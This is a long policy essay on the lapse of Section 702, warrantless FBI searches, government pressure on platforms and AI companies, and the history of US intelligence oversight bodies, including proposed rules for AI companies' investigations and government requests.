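Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, for the first time since 2008. The House had failed to pass an extension the day before, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reported. Collection continued because the law lets the court's existing certifications run until they expire, which the Brennan Center calculates will be in March 2027.

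In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress arrived, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. As of December 4, Congress had not renewed the law.

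Much of the disagreement is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for an American's messages. Supporters of a warrant requirement include civil liberties groups and, as News From The States reported, the conservative House Freedom Caucus. They argue that the government would have needed a court order to target the Ohio retiree and should not avoid that requirement by collecting the retiree's email through the engineer. In a terrorism case, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall largely agreed and found the FBI's warrantless searches "unreasonable" under the Fourth Amendment. But the judge let prosecutors keep their evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

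Opponents reply that the government already holds the messages lawfully and that a search collects nothing new. Three federal appeals courts have upheld incidental collection without a warrant. A warrant also requires probable cause, which agents rarely have when they first follow up a lead and may never have for a victim. When the FBI searched for potential victims of Russian hackers in 2021, it did not suspect those people of anything.

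Congress could make exceptions for victims and emergencies, so the objection about early leads is stronger. A warrant rule would delay some useful searches. But the analyst who searched for 19,000 donors could have shown probable cause for almost none of them. In April 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

A warrant requirement would also need enforcement. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of certain searches for Americans in ordinary criminal investigations. By September 2023 it had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required it. Agents also will not know that they need a warrant if they can single people out with a filter that the FBI does not treat as a search.

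### A specimen rule for AI companies

An AI company that investigates influence operations could adopt the following rule:

1. Investigators may open an inquiry only if specific facts suggest that an account has broken a written rule about conduct. A political opinion is never enough.
2. They may extend the inquiry to other accounts that show signs of shared control or coordination. They may not search for everyone who has made a particular political claim.
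3. Anything that brings up a chosen person's conversations counts as a search, including a filter, a click on a name or a question to an AI assistant. The system automatically records who ran the search, when and why. A lawyer must approve any search for more than ten people.
4. Files identify users by code. Someone outside the inquiry must approve revealing a name.
5. The company deletes a cleared user's conversations from its investigation files within 30 days. It deletes those from unresolved inquiries after one year and those from confirmed operations after three. It keeps the search records, without the conversations, for five years.
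6. The company may share a confirmed operation's accounts with other platforms. It may volunteer them to police only if the evidence points to a serious crime or a foreign government. It discloses any other user's name or conversations only if the law requires it or to prevent imminent serious harm.
7. Published reports do not identify users who were not running the operation.

Suppose the retiree asks a chatbot for ten comments about electricity bills, and a classifier flags the account because the comments resemble those of the Chinese operators. An investigator sees the account as "User 4817," finds no fake personas and closes the inquiry. The company deletes its copies within a month. If a colleague later asks the company's AI assistant to list everyone who has complained about electricity bills, the system should refuse and record the attempt.

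The broad definition of a search is meant to prevent a repeat of the FBI's filter problem, and AI could make that problem much worse. An investigator might have a model summarize a million conversations and then ask which users live in Ohio. The answer would single people out as the FBI's menu did, even though the investigator never typed anyone's name.

Logging has to be automatic because people are poor at reporting their own violations. In a report on FBI "assessments" (preliminary inquiries), Congress's auditing agency, GAO (2026), found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own breaches. The FBI itself thought this probably led to an undercount.

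The company also has to check that deletion works. In November 2020, an FBI software update introduced an error that stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. As a result, the FBI kept about 72 million items from Section 702 and other FISA surveillance for too long. Staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted, and the FBI passed on information from them 193 times. The company could catch such an error by adding test records to its files each month and checking that they are deleted on time.

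Another FBI tool automatically marked some items as empty. The deletion software may then have treated those items as reviewed, which would have let the FBI keep them longer. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by counting a model's summary as a review, so only a person's decision should extend a deletion deadline.

Section 702 gives Americans more protection than foreigners, but a company should protect all users equally. It often does not know a user's nationality, and even the FBI gets this wrong. In one quarter of 2024, the FBI recorded 2,275 searches for Americans, along with 56 that staff had wrongly labeled as not involving an American. The Justice Department's comprehensive audits cover only searches the FBI has labeled as involving Americans, so a wrong label can keep a search from being audited.

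Deleting files makes it harder to recognize operators who come back, as the users behind High Five apparently did. The company can reduce this problem by keeping technical details of confirmed operations, such as the addresses of their fake websites, while still deleting the conversations of people it cleared. Deletion can also destroy evidence of an organization's own misconduct, as happened when the NSA destroyed its early watch-list material. If the company kept a record of each search for longer than it kept the conversations, an auditor could see that someone had looked up the retiree without seeing what the retiree wrote.

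The limit on telling police is stricter than the one in Section 702, which allows agencies to pass on evidence of any crime. A real drawback is that a company following the specimen rule might stay silent about a minor fraud it discovered by accident. But if any offense were enough, a search for foreign propaganda could turn into a search for anything illegal in the conversations of people with certain opinions. The rule would also have stopped OpenAI from volunteering the accounts behind High Five to the Philippine police without evidence of a serious crime, since deceptive political comments are not necessarily criminal.

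### What AI companies have promised

In 2025 Anthropic's privacy guidance allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them as violations, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A published limit is better than none, but classifiers can also flag innocent requests. In the earlier low-threshold example, a company that kept every flagged request for two years would be storing about 50,000 innocent ones. If it kept the scores for seven years, it would still have a user's bad score after deleting the conversation that could show the score was a mistake.

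Anthropic has gone further toward masking. In 2024 it described Clio, a system that uses Claude to group conversations by topic and remove identifying details before employees see the results. For safety investigations, a small number of authorized staff could trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. This resembles the specimen rule if someone outside the inquiry must approve each trace.

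OpenAI's privacy policy from the same period was much more permissive about sharing. It allowed OpenAI to give personal data to government authorities and other companies in its industry if the company decided, at its own discretion, that a user had violated its terms. Users can learn from such a policy that their data may be shared, but the policy does little to limit that sharing.

OpenAI generally deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after users removed them, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. In May 2025 a federal court ordered it to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. The obligation lasted until that September. A privacy policy can't override such an order, so a company that wants to protect its users should store less in the first place.

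The companies' threat reports describe banned accounts, but usually omit how many other accounts investigators read, how many they cleared and how long the companies will keep the files. The FBI's annual figures have serious gaps, but outsiders can still use them to notice an increase and ask for an explanation. An AI company could publish the same kind of count without revealing its detection methods.

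AI companies also restrict surveillance by their customers. Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited tracking people or monitoring their communications without consent. In early 2026 OpenAI amended its agreement with the Defense Department to rule out intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons. The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, since the NSA did not intentionally target the Ohio retiree either. These terms also govern what customers do with the models, not what the companies' own investigators may look for in conversations the companies already hold.

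## Handling government requests and political pressure

A company that limits what it tells the government also has to decide how to respond when officials ask it to do things such as ban certain accounts or change how its model answers a political question. Lawyers call informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech "jawboning." Officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it, and American courts have been working out the difference for more than sixty years.

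### Booksellers and insurers

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to "encourage morality in youth." The commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, which supplied paperbacks to most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. In them, the commission typically thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, said that the police had the lists, and included a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. Silverstein collected the unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers "rather than face the possibility of some sort of a court action."

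The commission had no power to ban a book, and it argued that it was only advising booksellers of their legal rights. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily and that the system amounted to unconstitutional censorship. The Court still allowed police and prosecutors to talk privately with a distributor if they are genuinely trying to help it obey a valid law.

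Four publishers brought the case, which the Court allowed partly because a distributor that loses a few titles rarely has enough at stake to sue. An AI company has even less at stake when an official objects to one kind of political request. It earns almost nothing from a retiree's comments about electricity bills, while a regulator's goodwill may be worth a great deal. Like the publishers, the retiree has more reason to object but isn't the one the official contacts.

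A later case concerned Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018, shortly after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and offered to overlook unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA, and Lloyd's ended its ties with the group.

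In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Some of the NRA's insurance programs were illegal, but Vullo could not use those violations as leverage to suppress its opinions. She could still criticize the NRA as forcefully as any other citizen.

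Lower courts usually consider an official's tone and authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line between persuasion and coercion is still not always clear. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to stress that these factors are only guideposts, according to a summary of the case by NetChoice, a technology industry group.

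The Supreme Court did not decide whether Vullo would have to pay damages. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo had immunity, and the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reported that the justices let this ruling stand. An official can therefore lose the constitutional argument and still owe no damages, so a company can't rely on the fear of lawsuits to restrain officials.

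### How CISA moved from foreign interference to domestic posts

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018 to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, including election systems. *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, describes how CISA's work on speech began. In 2018 the secretary of homeland security set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force to deal with election disinformation, and officials began notifying social media platforms about false posts on voting.

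Much of this work was "switchboarding," in which state and local election officials, among others, sent CISA posts they considered false and CISA forwarded them to the platforms. A CISA official later testified that the agency did not check whether the posts came from abroad. It therefore forwarded Americans' posts under a program it had justified as a response to foreign interference.

In January 2021 CISA replaced the task force with a team of 15 full- and part-time staff who covered "mis-, dis-, and malinformation" in general. CISA defined malinformation as information based on fact but used out of context to mislead, harm or manipulate. The team's scope now included true statements by Americans, and the team soon produced material about COVID-19 as well as elections.

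*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority, blames the Biden administration for turning CISA into "the Thought Police." But the report's account begins with the 2020 election, when Trump was president and CISA was already forwarding domestic posts. The committee has a stronger case when it complains that nobody stopped CISA's move into monitoring domestic speech. In his audit, the inspector general recommended that the Department of Homeland Security develop a unified strategy against disinformation from foreign and domestic sources, without examining whether CISA should be monitoring Americans' speech.

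CISA attached a disclaimer to the posts it forwarded, stating that it made no recommendation and would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable," based on what a company decided. This is good practice and would help CISA under the *Vullo* test. However, CISA also warned in the disclaimer that the information might go to law enforcement or intelligence agencies, which a nervous company could read as a reason to cooperate.

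CISA had stopped switchboarding by mid-2022. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency did not use it in that year's election cycle.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four research groups, led by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington, formed the Election Integrity Partnership in the summer of 2020. Its analysts looked for false or misleading claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms.

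The partnership's final report counted 639 "tickets," each covering a claim or incident, which together contained 4,832 web addresses. Platforms acted on 35% of the addresses the partnership sent them, labeling 21%, removing 13% and putting 1% behind a warning. About 72% of the tickets concerned claims that could undermine confidence in the election's results, and fewer than 1% concerned foreign interference.

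Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan, argued that CISA had used the researchers to censor people on its behalf. Fox News' *Democrats tried to censor Big Tech censorship testimony* quotes an earlier committee report that said CISA had progressed from foreign disinformation to "all 'disinformation,' including Americans' speech." In November 2023 the committee published a 103-page report on the partnership. Its best evidence was an email of July 31, 2020, which Fox News attributed to a director at the Atlantic Council, one of the four groups. According to The Maine Wire, a conservative news site, the email described the partnership as created "at the request of DHS/CISA." The committee also listed people and outlets whose posts the partnership had flagged, including Trump, Senator Thom Tillis and the satirical site The Babylon Bee.

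Stanford replied that the idea had come from its own researchers and students, and that the government neither funded nor directed the 2020 project. The partnership reported posts that appeared to break the platforms' existing rules, and the platforms made the decisions. The researchers also objected to a widely repeated claim that they had censored 22 million tweets. They had collected that many for later analysis and flagged fewer than 3,000 to Twitter.

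The email is good evidence that CISA encouraged the partnership, even if researchers had the idea first. The partnership's own figures show that it dealt almost entirely with domestic speech. There is less evidence that platforms treated its reports as orders, since they did nothing about 65% of the reported addresses. But the fact that they acted on the other 35% doesn't establish that they decided independently. Testing that would require comparing the reported posts with similar unreported ones.

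The flagged posts came mostly from Trump's supporters. As with Twitter's suspensions, that alone doesn't prove bias, because the losing side made most of the claims that the 2020 election was stolen.

### Why the lawsuit failed

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies over CISA's work and over pressure on platforms about COVID-19. Some of the White House's messages to Facebook were hostile. One official, unhappy with Facebook's answers about vaccine misinformation, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House spokespeople also publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts.

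In July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that several agencies had probably broken the law. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), holding that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to ask for the order.

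The problem was causation. The plaintiffs had to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's speech on it. Because they wanted to stop future pressure, they also had to show that such pressure and restriction were likely to happen again. The platforms had started restricting such posts on their own. Facebook, for instance, expanded its rules on COVID-19 in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also told the White House several times that posts it disliked did not break their rules.

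Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit, relied on a CISA spreadsheet that listed one of the site's articles. The spreadsheet indicated that the Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, had reported the article to Twitter, and it did not record whether Twitter had acted. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest case, but Facebook had begun restricting Hines before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the time Hines sued in 2022, those contacts had become much less frequent.

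The majority also thought many of Judge Doughty's findings were clearly wrong. For example, he had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House, but the record concerned a request to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

The Supreme Court did not decide in *Murthy* whether the government did anything wrong, though the case is often cited as proof that it did not. The Court accepted that officials had "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' choices, but expressed no view on whether they had coerced anyone. It also left open whether strong encouragement without a threat can violate the Constitution. In dissent, Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought that the plaintiff Jill Hines had standing and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional."

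A chatbot user would find it even harder than Hines did to prove causation. Hines at least knew that Facebook had restricted certain posts and roughly when. If an official persuaded an AI company to make its model less willing to criticize a policy, users would see only a refusal or a bland answer, and nobody outside the company would have the dates that *Murthy* requires.

### The consent decrees of 2026

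The case went back to Judge Doughty, but by then the government had changed sides. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the Biden administration of censorship. The parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

For ten years, the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars CISA, the CDC and the Surgeon General's office from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them restrict protected speech. The agencies also may not directly control the platforms' moderation decisions. Both bans cover only content posted by the plaintiffs, who by then were Hoft, Hines, the doctor Aaron Kheriaty and the two states. Two other doctors had left the case after taking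 jobs in the Trump administration.

Officials may still give platforms information that the platforms "are free to use as they wish," and may say publicly that a post is wrong. If an agency breaks the decree, the plaintiffs must give it at least 15 business days to fix the problem. After that, the judge can only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare the statement void. This is a weak remedy, because a threat may already have worked by the time the agency withdraws it.

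Senator Eric Schmitt filed the original suit as Missouri's attorney general, and his office (2026) celebrated the decree as the first concrete limit on how certain officials deal with social media companies. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* quotes a Washington Post editorial that praised it as an example for future litigants to "throw back in the government's face." The decree may well be useful in that way, but the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* goes too far in presenting it as protection for the American people generally. It does not cover the White House or the FBI, and the government admitted no wrongdoing. The two sides had come to agree politically, so no court tested the disputed evidence.

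The decree doesn't cover AI companies either. A retiree who uses a chatbot would have to rely on the First Amendment itself, and would face the same problems of proof as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

A second settlement, in April 2026, could apply more broadly. The conservative publishers of The Daily Wire and The Federalist had joined Texas in suing the State Department over the Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda. They alleged that the center had promoted tools used against American news outlets. The *Consent Decree* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas bars the department from asking third parties to use electronic tools to knowingly suppress Americans' protected speech. This provision doesn't list particular platforms, so it appears to cover such a request to an AI company.

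The Texas decree also draws a sensible boundary between foreign and domestic speech. The department may still use such tools internally to examine speech with "a direct nexus to a foreign operation" that threatens national security. When it funds new tools against foreign threats, recipients of the money must make reasonable efforts to avoid accidentally suppressing Americans' speech, for instance by limiting where a tool works. But the decree binds only one department, and only the parties can enforce it.

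### Pressure from the other direction

The Trump administration presents these settlements as part of a wider effort to end viewpoint control. In May 2026 it settled a case brought by Alex Berenson, a writer whom Twitter had banned in 2021 over posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The Justice Department (2026) accused the previous administration of "blatant viewpoint discrimination." The Trump administration has also put pressure on AI companies and content moderators.

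Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That December, the Office of Management and Budget directed agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Vendors can largely comply by supplying documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and by giving users a way to report biased answers.

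Supporters argue that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys. The order does not regulate models sold to the public, and a ban on hidden partisan judgments protects users of every opinion. It also responded to real failures, such as Google's image generator depicting popes and America's founders as people of other races or sexes.

Critics point out that the order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, as an example of the "dogma" that models must avoid. A company that wants to keep federal contracts therefore knows which side's complaints are likely to matter. Training one model for the government and another for everyone else may also be too expensive. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may define what its money pays for but may not use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the program. Under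 that ruling, the government could probably contract for a neutral chatbot for its own use, but it probably could not threaten the contract because of how the public version answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political neutrality within four months of the order. The order may have encouraged them to do so, but the timing alone can't establish that. Publishing a test is a much better response to political pressure than quietly changing a model.

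Visa policy affects the people who moderate content. Many technology workers need H-1B visas, and in early December 2025 the State Department told consular staff to check applicants' résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work in areas such as fact-checking, content moderation and online safety. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to make American platforms suppress American opinions.

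The administration's defenders see no reason to admit foreigners who have helped to censor Americans. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (2025) argues that moderation teams also detect foreign influence operations, financial fraud and child exploitation, often using language skills that are hard to find in the United States. It describes the visa instruction as covering all moderation, but the wording Reuters published told staff to reject only people responsible for or complicit in censoring protected expression. Even so, a moderator who removes fake Russian accounts cannot know how a consular officer will interpret "censorship," and has good reason to avoid the work.

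The administration has also pressed a company directly. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Apple removed it the same day. Bondi argued that the app endangered agents, which would be a legitimate concern. The Missouri decree, which the government signed five months later, does not cover Apple or the Justice Department.

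AI companies are now more exposed to this pressure because they may need the government's cooperation to release a model. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models until July 1, and OpenAI limited an initial release at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concluded that companies in practice face a licensing system.

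There are serious security reasons to examine powerful models before release. There is no public evidence that officials have demanded political changes in return for approval, but companies might make such changes without an explicit demand. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court observed that people are less likely to feel free to disregard an official with greater and more direct authority over them. If an official who can delay a release complains that a model's answers are too favorable to data center opponents, the company may treat the complaint as a condition of approval. Written criteria and deadlines for approval would reduce this risk, because a company could then challenge a delay unrelated to security.

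The Senate Commerce Committee's report warned of a similar problem and recommended that Congress first prevent federal AI programs from restricting speech, and only then consider new AI regulation. That advice applies to the current arrangement regardless of which party is in power.

The administration's supporters are right that earlier officials pushed companies to restrict lawful opinions, and its critics are right that it uses some of the same methods. The settlements are the strongest part of the administration's record because they restrict officials. The visa policy and the informal licensing, however, give officials more ways to punish a company or its staff for decisions about speech.

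### The cost of cutting contact

A company could avoid jawboning by refusing to talk to the government at all, but it would lose useful evidence. For example, OpenAI's investigators can see what a user asks ChatGPT to write but not who pays the user, which an intelligence agency might know.

In September 2020, Facebook removed a small Russian network that ran a fake news site called Peace Data, after the FBI tipped it off about the network's activity outside Facebook. The site had hired real freelance journalists, including Americans, who apparently did not know who ran it. The tip helped Facebook act against the operators' accounts without looking for everyone who shared the site's left-wing opinions.

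Such tips can stop suddenly. Meta reported that the government stopped sharing information about foreign election interference in July 2023, the month of Judge Doughty's order. Sharing later resumed, but in February 2025 Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that had handled much of this work. Free Press, a media advocacy group, argued after *Murthy* that officials should be able to give companies facts about foreign interference and threats of violence. The decrees in both the Missouri and Texas cases allow this.

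Government information can also mislead. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked material, as it had in 2016. Some platforms then banned posts containing hacked material. About a month before the vote, several of them suppressed a news report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, because they believed it came from a Russian operation. Prosecutors later presented the laptop's contents in court as authentic.

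The FBI's warning was reasonable, but it contained no evidence about that story. The Peace Data tip concerned a specific network that Facebook could investigate for itself. A company should welcome evidence about who controls an account and be much more skeptical of general warnings that a political story or opinion may be foreign.

### A procedure for requests

The following procedure builds on Citron's proposals for social media platforms and adapts them to AI companies:

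1. **One channel.** Officials send all requests to a single office. An employee who receives a call or a private message writes down what the official said and forwards it within one working day.
2. **A written legal basis.** The official gives a name, an agency and the law that requires the company to act, or states that the request is voluntary.
3. **A log.** The company records the exact request, any mention of contracts, investigations or model approvals, and its decision. It also notes whether it had already planned to take the same action.
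4. **Review under the company's own rules.** The reviewer sees the evidence but not which agency sent it. A second reviewer must approve any action against a user.
5. **User notice.** The company tells affected users within 30 days which agency made the request and how to appeal. If a court order or an active investigation requires a delay, someone reviews the delay every 90 days.
6. **Publication.** Twice a year, the company publishes the number of requests by agency, type and outcome. It publishes the full text of any request to change a rule or a model, unless the law forbids it.

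Different requests need different answers:

| What an official sends | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Evidence that certain accounts belong to a covert operation | Checks the evidence and investigates those accounts |
| A complaint about an opinion or claim | Logs it and takes no action against users |
| A court order for a user's data | Has a lawyer check it, then provides only what it requires |
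| A request to change a model's political answers | Replies in writing and tests any later change with paired prompts |

Suppose an official at the Interior Department phones an AI company's head of policy. The official says China is behind the opposition to data centers and asks the company to stop its chatbot from writing comments against them. The official adds that the department would like to help with the company's planned data center on federal land.

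The head of policy writes this down, including the remark about the land, which could count as an inducement under *Vullo*. The company asks for the legal basis and any evidence. If the official provides neither, the company declines the request, continues to let the retiree in Ohio ask for comments about electricity bills, and includes the request in its next report.

If the official instead sends a list of 40 accounts and records of payments from a Chinese contractor, the company should investigate. If it found that 35 accounts used invented American identities and five belonged to real people who repeated the same claims, it would ban only the 35. The log contains the date of the request and the company's reasons, so a user who challenged a ban could obtain the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

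Requiring written requests will slow the company down in an emergency. If an official reports an imminent threat to someone's life, the company can act on a phone call and complete the record the next day. A false claim about an election result may also be urgent, but the company should still decide under its own rules.

Officials can also get around the procedure for handling requests by making threats in speeches or interviews. The company should log these threats and any related changes it makes in the following months. It would be harder to deal with an executive who changes a model to please the government before anyone asks. Regular paired-prompt tests might detect the change, but they would not reveal the motive.

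A company that depends on the government's approval may be afraid to publish these requests. Officials can exploit a company's reluctance to stand alone, as they did with ITT in 1945. AI companies could adopt the same procedure together and publish on the same day, so that none of them has to stand alone. The Senate Commerce Committee has proposed a channel through which platforms could report jawboning. Congress should extend it to AI companies and bar any agency that approves their models from controlling it.

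## Building oversight that can stop a practice

A log of government requests protects people only if someone outside the team that keeps it can read it and act on it. How well an outside body can do this depends on which records it sees, who appoints and removes its members, whether it can halt a practice, whether it must publish its findings, and whether it can work with empty seats. American officials have tried several combinations of these features since the Church Committee reported in 1976.

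### The reforms of 1976 to 1978

In March 1976, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI's domestic security investigations. Agents could open a full investigation only if specific facts pointed to violence and a federal crime. A full investigation ended after a year unless the Justice Department approved an extension in writing. The FBI had investigated the NAACP for more than twenty-five years, and under this rule someone would have had to justify continuing that investigation every year.

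The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to about 600 by the fall of 1976. Most of the drop came before the guidelines took effect, while Congress and the press were exposing the old programs.

The guidelines were weak because any later attorney general could rewrite them. Congress considered a statute to govern the FBI but never passed one. William French Smith loosened the rules in 1983. In 2002 John Ashcroft let agents attend public events and search the web without suspecting a particular crime. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created "assessments," which agents can open without specific facts to justify them. The guidelines still forbid investigating people solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects.

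They also had a gap for cases involving foreign influence. In 1983 the FBI began a nationwide investigation of CISPES, an American group that opposed US policy in El Salvador, after an informant claimed that it was helping Salvadoran guerrillas. The FBI treated this as an international terrorism case, so it used a separate, partly classified set of guidelines. Agents collected information on more than 2,000 people and 1,000 groups. The FBI closed the case in 1985, after Justice Department lawyers concluded that the group's activities were political. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the affair only after activists obtained the files through a public records request.

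The Senate had created that committee in 1976, and the House set up its own in 1977. Intelligence agencies must keep both "fully and currently informed," and Congress can cut off a program's funding. But the committees rely heavily on what the agencies tell them, and members can rarely repeat it in public. In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials hid arms sales to Iran from both committees. Congress responded in 1991 with stricter rules on reporting covert operations.

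The third reform was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978. The chief justice chooses its eleven members from among sitting federal judges. They have lifetime appointments as judges, so a president cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. The court can refuse a surveillance request or impose conditions on it. But it reviews the government's applications and reports and rarely sees the intercepted messages, and for decades it heard almost exclusively from the government's lawyers.

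Section 702 loosened the court's control by replacing individual approval of targets abroad with an annual review. A 2015 law strengthened that control by providing for outside advisers who can argue against the government, and they now comment on every annual renewal of Section 702. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, one adviser's arguments led the court to restrict when agencies may reveal Americans' names while vetting travelers, though the post suggests this restriction may be excessive.

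### Who stopped the bulk phone records program

Each of these bodies had a chance to deal with the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the surveillance court began approving in 2006. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed it to obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they reasonably suspected of having a link to terrorism.

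In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively." For about six months, the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each search. The court could therefore halt a practice, but it had been renewing the program for more than two and a half years without knowing about the violation, until the government reported it.

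The court also did not explain the program's legal basis in an opinion until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had disclosed the program to journalists. The intelligence committees had known about it for years. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act in secret, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining how.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

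Congress had created another watchdog in 2004, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to review counterterrorism programs. At first it was part of the White House, and the president could dismiss its members at will. White House staff heavily edited its first annual report, and its only Democrat resigned. In 2007 Congress turned the board into an independent agency, as Members of Congress (2025) recounted in a court brief defending it.

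The board has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Its members can examine classified records that most members of Congress never see. The table compares it with the earlier institutions.

| Body | Records it sees | Who chooses and removes members | Can it stop a practice? | Must it publish? | Effect of empty seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | What agencies provide or a subpoena obtains | Leaders in each chamber | Only by persuading Congress to act | No | Small |
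| Justice Department reviewers | FBI case files | Attorney general | Yes | No | Small |
| Surveillance court | Applications and compliance reports | Chief justice chooses; president cannot remove | Yes | Significant rulings, after declassification | Small, since one judge can hear a case |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records and interviews | President nominates, Senate confirms; removal is in dispute | No | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Severe, since it needs three members |

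The board's best-known success was its January 2014 report on the phone records program. A 3–2 majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The government had argued that all phone records were relevant because some of them might lead to a terrorist. The majority thought this reading would leave the word "relevant" with almost no meaning.

The board had also asked the agencies for evidence that the program worked. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenters objected that judges had repeatedly approved the program and that it could be useful even without a dramatic success, for example by ruling out a domestic connection to a foreign plot.

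In May 2015, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program, and in June Congress banned bulk collection under that law. The NSA continued the program until that November. The Members of Congress call the board's report instrumental. The report's influence is hard to separate from that of Snowden's disclosures, without which there might have been no report. But the board did answer the agencies' claim that the program was indispensable, which it could do only because it had seen the classified cases.

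In July 2014 the same five people reached a very different conclusion about Section 702. They found that Congress had clearly authorized the core of the program and that the program had produced valuable intelligence. Unlike the phone program, it collected the communications of particular foreign targets. The board still thought that incidental collection and searches for Americans' communications brought parts of the program "close to the line" of what the Constitution allows, and it recommended tighter rules. These opposite conclusions within six months suggest that the members were judging the evidence and not just following their general attitude toward surveillance.

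By 2023 the board had new members and more evidence of improper FBI searches. It again judged Section 702 valuable, but three members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' communications. The other two, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, voted against the report. Congress adopted many reforms the next year but did not require court approval for these searches.

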